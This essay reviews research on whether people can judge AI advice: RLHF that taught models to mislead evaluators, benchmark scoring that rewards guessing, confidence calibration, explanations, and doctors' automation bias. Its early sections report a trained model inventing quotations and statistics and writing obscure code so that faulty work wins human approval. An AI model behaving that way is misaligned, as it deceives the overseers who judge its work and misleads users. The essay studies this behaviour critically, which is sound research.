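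In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which answer was right, and the readers could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct and paid evaluators more for correct judgments.

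The researchers trained two small models and compared each with its earlier version on 250 questions. For the question-answering task, they tried two reward models, one built from Chatbot Arena votes and one from people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests per program.

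| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

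The models' accuracy barely changed. With Chatbot Arena votes as the source, it stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. Evaluators in the second row were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after, so they had not become careless. The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so it shows that the trained version gave more convincing wrong answers to the same questions.

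The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, and evaluators found the invented quotations and statistics more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and its error was easy to find.

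### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before it reached the model being trained. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

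The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy barely rose above chance. Most of the gain therefore came from letting both models see the facts.

They reran only one of the three setups, and without human evaluators. In the programming task, they found milder versions of the same issue, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that shortened texts are common in training software and that hiding the story was realistic because real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

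The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. The original paper never mentioned the shortened stories, and a developer who noticed them would treat them as a fault. But the human results still describe what happened to those evaluators, and the two studies are compatible. When Wen and colleagues ran a further test that rewarded actual rather than apparent correctness, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often. Training seems to produce accuracy when the reward is based on a reliable check of whether answers are right, and empty persuasiveness when it isn't. A rater with a minute to spend on a question about drug metabolism may not be able to check the answer reliably. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has already led to misleading behavior in commercial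 systems trained on users' own feedback. No one has measured how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

### Why guessing pays

Training on human approval cannot be the only source of confident errors, because models make them before anyone has rated their answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

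Kalai and colleagues proved that errors of this kind follow from learning to predict text, even if the text contains no mistakes. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors, with the base model's own probabilities used to sort them. The share of errors in what the model writes is then at least

2 × (share it sorts wrongly) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − (a measure of miscalibration)

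For birthdays, the second term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The third is usually small too, because training on prediction pushes a base model towards calibration. That leaves the first term, which is large for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

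Later training could fix this by teaching the model to decline. A system that looked answers up in a small database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how they are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, which is never less than the zero it would get for declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

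They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score of a guess becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to decline.

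| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 0.5) | Penalty 3 (threshold 0.75) | Penalty 9 (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The rule expresses the decision threshold as a penalty for errors. A test that matched the pharmacist's threshold of 20/21 would deduct 20 points for each error.

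Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, but the claim that this keeps real models overconfident is an inference from incentives. Researchers could test it directly by training the same model with and without credit for "I don't know" and comparing the results.

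Some evaluators have since adopted penalties for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for errors but not for declining to answer. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. Each error deducts one point, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. When it did not produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. The Gemini 4 model with the lowest rate of such errors did so 4% of the time. This rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, since a system that declined every question would get the best possible rate, 0%.

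With a penalty of 20 points, Fable 5.2's answers would have earned about −161, far worse than declining everything. A model that knew of the penalty might decline more often, however. The size of the penalty can also change which model looks better. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 would therefore score higher on a test that counts only right answers. With wrong answers subtracted, it scored slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

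### Plausibility in place of judgment

A broader argument is that no change to scoring can help, because a text predictor has no judgment to express. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc describe an LLM's answer as a random walk through a network of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. They argue that nothing in this process aims at truth, and that true and false continuations come from the same distribution. In their view, a larger model estimates the probabilities better, which makes its text more fluent but not more valid, and connecting it to documents makes it more convincing "rather than more knowing".

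They call the resulting condition Epistemia, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and the user gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Search engines left people to compare documents and judge for themselves, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer that hides the differences between its sources.

Producing text one word at a time doesn't show that a model fails to track facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Whether a model tracks facts depends on how it arrives at its probabilities, and predicting accurate text well can require tracking the facts the text is about. A model cannot reliably complete sums it has never seen unless something in it carries out the addition. Likewise, a model that predicts the conclusions of new pharmacology papers must contain something that varies with which drugs interact. But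 training text also includes misconceptions and fiction, and good prediction reproduces those too. How far a model tracks the facts is therefore an empirical question, and it may differ between sums, drug interactions and the birthdays of obscure people.

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a weighted combination of these numbers gave well-calibrated estimates of whether the model's answers were right. This counts against the claim that nothing inside a model separates true answers from false ones. A pharmacist could use such a signal whether or not it amounts to judgment.

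However, the same research supports the practical half of the argument. The combination that governed the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to the one that tracked accuracy (their similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The models therefore contained information about their accuracy that users could not read in the answers. When the researchers used the internal estimate of accuracy to steer the stated confidence, calibration improved substantially.

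### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Most users can see only the confidence a model puts into words. In small models, this stated confidence is nearly useless for judging whether an answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to its words are better than its stated confidence for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Preference training may be part of the cause, since several studies have found that it pushes stated confidence further towards certainty.

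Larger models do better, but unevenly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and reported 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than guessing at 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models.

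The tie with the human volunteer is less impressive than it looks, because the Brier score also rewards being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual confidence ratings scored 0.040 better than that. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, which would give 0.208 by the same method, and scored 0.103 better. By this measure, the volunteer was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

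Models can also change their answers under pressure from users. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when they were right, while the smaller Llama-4-Scout was overconfident in its wrong answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely prone to changing its answer when a user flatly contradicted it.

Results are less favourable for questions that resemble office work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six leading models answer 41 questions from folders of synthetic financial documents, three times each. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and many irrelevant ones as well in the other. The likelihood ratios below, calculated from Sánchez's counts, compare how often right and wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

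| Model and folder | Average confidence, among answers at 90% or more | Share of those answers that were right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 98.4% | 81.4% | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 94.5% | 94.8% | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 93.5% | 88.9% | 1.9 |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer, so its confidence could not help anyone identify the wrong ones. Fable 5's confidence was informative and, in that condition, almost perfectly calibrated. Its ratios are rough because they are based on 13 wrong answers in one condition and 23 in the other.

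Sánchez's automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller. In the full-folder condition, the six models together gave 72% of their wrong answers with at least 80% confidence, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about half. Regrading cannot change GPT-5.6-sol's ratio of 1.0, because all its answers fell in the same confidence band.

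If Fable 5's better ratio carried over to questions about drugs, a confident answer would raise the pharmacist's odds from 4:1 to almost 9:1, or about 90%, still below the 95% threshold for dispensing.

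## Fact-checking experiments: whether explanations and sources help people judge

Many AI systems now offer explanations, source documents and step-by-step reasoning. Unlike a confidence figure, these give users something to examine. Any of them could make users more likely to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but could also just make them accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

Older experiments had mixed results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking an answer easier than redoing the task.

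The two findings are compatible if an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check independently, and otherwise only makes the answer more persuasive. For example, a pharmacist given the page number of the right monograph can check an answer in a minute, but three paragraphs about liver enzymes would add reading without giving the pharmacist a quicker way to find out whether any of it is true.

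Here, the likelihood ratio of people's acceptance is the rate at which they accept right advice divided by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. This hypothesis predicts that an explanation people can use to check the advice should increase the ratio, while one that only persuades should raise both rates and change the ratio little.

### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, had labelled each claim true or false after reading two passages of evidence about it. Four of its verdicts were wrong. Participants saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could click to open both passages. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

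The researchers varied the explanation. One group read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the model's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the two passages. The rest saw only the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence.

| Explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Likelihood ratio | Participants who opened every passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
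| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 | 55% |

The differences in reliance between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. If following right advice and declining wrong advice both count as correct, each group was correct 68% to 70% of the time. Participants never had to say whether a claim was true, though, so declining wrong advice doesn't show that they had found the mistake.

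Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the explanation in 52%, the verdict in 41%, the certainty figure in 31% and their own knowledge in 20%. Only three people never opened a passage. The model labelled one claim, that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, as true with 73% certainty. A passage from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags", so anyone who read it could see that the claim was too broad without knowing any chemistry.

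Every group in Warren and colleagues' experiment had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot establish their conclusion that this access enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the final version of the study and an analysis that comes a little closer to testing that conclusion. Participants followed the AI in 50% of the decisions for which they reported using the evidence and in 64% of the others. But these figures combine right and wrong advice, and people who distrusted the system also tended to use the evidence more, so the gap may partly reflect general suspicion.

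The explanations, which quoted or summarised the passages, did save people effort. Participants who had them opened fewer passages, and their judgments were not detectably worse. This fits the hypothesis, since a pointer to the relevant sentence makes checking easier. But opening fewer passages is only safe if the quotations are fair, and Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on selective quotation could be highly persuasive.

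The certainty figure, by contrast, misled people. The researchers had chosen the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong at both high and low certainty. The figure therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, but participants followed 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They could not have known that the figure was uninformative, and the instructions had told them that a high score meant the verdict was probably correct.

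The passages in this experiment were short and sat beside the advice. In an early trial, the researchers asked people only whether each claim was true, and these testers often read the evidence and ignored the AI. In everyday use, most people don't open the sources. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of participants opened the links an AI system supplied. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them. Unopened sources can still affect belief. According to a review of earlier experiments in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the support behind them is weak.

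### Reasoning that people can barely check

Palod and colleagues studied people who had no evidence to consult. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers from the open model DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the vocabulary but mostly could not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

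| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

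In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning persuades people without informing them. The paper concludes the same about one-sided arguments, which fits the figures better because those arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though not equally. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point gap, such as the apparent benefit of seeing both sides, could easily be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

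The results for the full reasoning don't fit the hypothesis well. If people could not check the reasoning, it should have raised acceptance of wrong answers too, but it didn't. Perhaps they could check some of it, since spotting a mistake in a calculation is easier than doing the whole calculation. Among participants who said they did not know how to solve a problem, accuracy was 59% with the full reasoning and 47% with the answer alone. But the experiment did not record whether they had found any mistakes, so this explanation is a guess.

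Participants' feeling that they understood how the AI reached its answer was only slightly informative about whether the answer was right, but they treated it as much stronger evidence. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they said the reasoning had helped them understand, compared with 36% when they said it had not. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and 44% in the second.

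### Reasoning with a planted error

Readers judge reasoning better when it is short and each step is easy to test. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for mistakes in GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning. The solutions averaged about four steps. The researchers planted one error in some of them, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and presented the solutions in six formats.

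With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located the planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound solutions. With direct answers, which offer little reasoning to inspect, they located it 60% of the time. The most popular format, preferred by 26% of participants, set out a plan and then carried it out. With that format, people located only 57.1% of the errors and reported an error in 19.2% of the sound solutions. People were therefore at least 12 times as likely to report an error in a flawed solution as in a sound one when they read plain steps, but at most about 5 times as likely when the solution began with a plan.

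Each person judged each format once in this task, so each of these percentages is based on fewer than 50 judgments. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, whereas a busy professional reading advice may not be looking for any. Still, the result matches the hypothesis's prediction for steps that a reader can redo in a few seconds. It also shows that people's preferences are a bad way to choose a format.

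Errors are harder to notice when an explanation leaves something out than when it says something wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI judgment each about whether the behaviour in a pictured scene was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. Participants reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% where it included an invented detail and 39% where it left out something important. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound. The researchers found that omissions were the most common type of error in the reasoning of six real models.

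A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but has to know what should have been there to find an omission. If an AI system's reasoning about two drugs never mentions the patient's failing kidneys, a pharmacist could check every step and find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, the pharmacist has to start from the patient's record or the drug monograph.

Rewriting the reasoning in a confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", lowered by about 39% the odds that a participant would report an error, but it did not change how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system. Park and colleagues had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so their results show which errors people miss but not whether displaying the reasoning helped.

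### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

Displayed reasoning may not be a record of how the model reached its answer, though people often read it as one. In 83% of cases, participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same in only 57% of cases about the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 had actually generated. Many commercial systems show a summary instead of the original reasoning, which adds another step between the computation and the reader.

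Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful when it reflects the computation behind the answer. One way to test this is to change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on that step. Another is to remove the knowledge stated in the reasoning from the model's parameters and ask the question again.

These tests give inconsistent results. Sun and collaborators trained three medium-sized models to do better on one test at a time, then measured them on six. Improvements on tests that alter the question or the written reasoning usually did not carry over to other tests of that kind. Training on the tests that remove knowledge gave more consistent gains. Sun concludes that current tests do not measure a single property, so any published rate of unfaithful reasoning depends heavily on the test used.

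Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning is also dangerous because phrases such as "first I identify the relevant variables" make a system look as if it thinks. They accept that this alone would not make people defer to it, since humans think too and nobody would ask just any human to calculate a dose. People defer when they also regard the system as superior, and the long-standing image of machines as precise and objective encourages that view. People can then accept the system's verdict instead of weighing the evidence themselves. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't" when explanations contradicted known medical facts.

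This paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. *Watching AI Think* (2026) offers some support for the paper's starting point. When a chatbot displayed its thinking, users described it as "logical", "professional" and "reliable", but these descriptions don't measure deference. Palod and colleagues found that showing the full reasoning did not increase acceptance of wrong answers, which counts against the idea that displayed reasoning always makes people defer.

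Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging the practice of asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. Whether that is wise depends on what users do with the reasons. If a pharmacist follows a dose calculation line by line and every line is correct, the calculation supports the dose even if the model reached it some other way. Faithfulness to how the model reached its answer matters when the pharmacist uses the text as evidence about the model, such as evidence that it took kidney function into account. Lack and colleagues also correctly point out that a model can give a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, so better faithfulness would not remove the need to check the answer against something else. But withholding the reasoning would take away the steps that let Lim and colleagues' participants find nearly every planted error.

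### Results that cheaper checking does not explain

Sources sometimes help people who never open them. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which listing sources was associated with lower overreliance, although participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the credibility of the sources may explain this better than their contents, since the researchers had chosen reliable sources with correct information. If so, the benefit might disappear when a system attaches reputable sources to claims they do not support.

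Arguments on both sides are another difficult case. They give people more to read but no new way to check an answer, and the same model writes both. Yet Palod and colleagues' participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), when the model's own guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for each of two possible answers were more accurate than people who saw no arguments. That result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. Each argument may offset some of the other's persuasive effect. This would fit the claim that explanations people can't check act as persuasion, but it would also mean that a system can reduce overreliance without making answers easier to check.

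Hiding the AI's answer can also reduce overreliance, but it can make people less accurate when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had right, with no reliable gain on those it had wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. However, their accuracy on the questions the model had right was 25 points lower than when they saw the two answers.

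The hypothesis also risks becoming circular. A solution that begins with a plan looks easier to check than a plain list of steps, and slightly more of Lim and colleagues' participants preferred it, but they found fewer errors in it. If we decide afterwards that the solution with a plan must have taken more effort to check, no result could refute the hypothesis. A proper test would measure that effort separately. Researchers could give everyone the same advice, half of it wrong, and show one group a passage of evidence beside it, put the same passage behind a link for a second group, and give a third group no passage. They could then time the checks in each group. If the hypothesis is right, people should accept more wrong advice as checking takes longer, while their acceptance of right advice should change much less.

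## Clinical trials with planted errors: doctors and AI diagnoses

Few people in the fact-checking experiments had any training in the subject they were judging. Doctors have training and can look things up, so they ought to catch more of an AI system's mistakes. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested this by planting mistakes in a model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025.

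All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to assess a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases). For each one, they could use their ordinary reference sources and choose whether to read GPT-4o's recommendation. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant", but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

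Three doctors who did not know which advice each participant had received graded the answers.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (overall score) | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two measures overlap heavily, though, because under the registered scoring a doctor could earn 18 points for the top diagnosis and at most one point for each of the other items. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, allowed at most two points for the top diagnosis.

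These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole 14-point loss came from the other three cases, which would have had an average loss of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among doctors who read a flawed recommendation. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether training helps, only that 20 hours of it did not prevent automation bias.

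### The cost of errors and the value of the tool

The comparison group had error-free AI advice, and no group worked without AI. The 14 points therefore measure the harm from replacing good advice with bad in half of the cases, rather than the effect of giving doctors the tool.

An earlier trial by the same team did include doctors without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. These scores are evidently not on the same scale as those from the planted-error trial, where doctors with GPT-4o and no planted errors scored 84.9%. Comparing the 42.6% with the 73.3% from the planted-error trial therefore doesn't show that advice with errors in half the cases is much better than none.

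A short formula shows what a trial would have to measure. Let *a* be a doctor's accuracy alone, *b* the doctor's accuracy with right advice and *c* the accuracy with wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the doctor's overall accuracy is (1 − *e*) × *b* + *e* × *c*. This is higher than *a* when

*e* < (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *c*)

Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time without advice, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. The advice helps on average as long as it is wrong less than 50% of the time ((0.90 − 0.75) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60)). This limit varies a good deal from doctor to doctor.

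| Illustrative doctor | Alone (*a*) | Right advice (*b*) | Wrong advice (*c*) | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Catches fewer of the AI's errors | 75% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| More accurate alone | 85% | 90% | 60% | 17% |

The values for *b* and *c* in the first row are fairly close to those the Lahore trial implies for the top diagnosis. If doctors in both groups scored 90.5% with sound advice, those who averaged 76.1% overall must have scored about 62% on the flawed cases, or 54% based on the adjusted difference. The trial provides no value for *a*.

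*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same gap. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. After an opening run of correct suggestions, 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. At that error rate, very experienced readers would have rated about 71% correctly overall and inexperienced readers about 62%, so the advice would have helped each group only if its accuracy without the advice was lower than that.

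The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake caused by wrong advice did twice as much harm as one that right advice prevented, the limit in the first row of the table would fall from 50% to 33%. The formula applies to a hospital's one-time decision to adopt a tool. A doctor needs to know whether the recommendation for a particular patient is right, and can't determine that from the tool's average performance.

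### Errors that a model makes by itself

Planted errors can reduce a doctor's accuracy more than natural ones, because researchers can plant them in easy cases that the doctor would have got right alone. A model's own errors tend to occur in hard cases, which the doctor might have got wrong anyway.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied naturally occurring errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, for whom the researchers had chosen difficult conditions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctor could see in 140 consultations but not in the other 120.

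The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis first 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for doctors who could not. Much of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the assistant. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The hidden suggestions make it possible to estimate every term in the formula. The figures below show how often the doctor's first diagnosis was correct. They are calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that when the doctor and the assistant were both right, they were also counted as agreeing.

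| Assistant's suggestion | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% (73 of 89) | 64% (47 of 73) |
| Wrong | 12% (6 of 51) | 30% (14 of 47) |

Unaided doctors were right about twice as often in cases the assistant got right as in cases it got wrong, so the two did tend to struggle with the same patients. A single value of *a* is then too crude, and the condition for net benefit becomes

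*e* < gain from right advice ÷ (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)

Here the gain when the assistant was right and the loss when it was wrong were both about 18 points, so it would help on average if it was wrong less than about half the time. It was wrong 38% of the time, and doctors' accuracy on this measure rose from 51% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the study's main measure, whether any of up to three submitted diagnoses was correct, adjusted accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase.

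Doctors could not consult reference works in either condition, which probably makes the assistant look more useful than it would be in a clinic. The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its affiliations. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. That result is shaky because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases' difficulty by how well unaided doctors had done on them. If those doctors got lucky on a case, it would count as easy, and the assistant would seem to do harm.

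### Second opinions from other models

If average accuracy isn't enough, doctors need a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time both groups saw planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be substantial or quite small.

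According to the registered plan from Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 set the traffic light by rating their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three were completely confident. GPT-5.1 had also given the recommendation being rated.

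The trial tested the two cues together, although they gave doctors different kinds of information. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could not help a doctor tell a flawed recommendation from a sound one. It may also have set the wrong starting expectation, because half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed by design, whatever ChatGPT scores on standard tests. The traffic light could vary from case to case, so it was the more likely source of useful information.

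How much information other models' confidence carries depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, as with Goldman's guru and follower. As an invented example, suppose 80% of recommendations are right and other models express confidence in 90% of those. Suppose they also express confidence in 90% of the wrong ones when they share the mistake, but in only 10% when they don't.

| Share of mistakes in common | Confidence expressed in wrong recommendations | Likelihood ratio of confidence | Chance the recommendation is right |
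|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9 | 97% |
| A quarter | 30% | 3 | 92% |
| Half | 50% | 1.8 | 88% |
| All | 90% | 1 | 80% |

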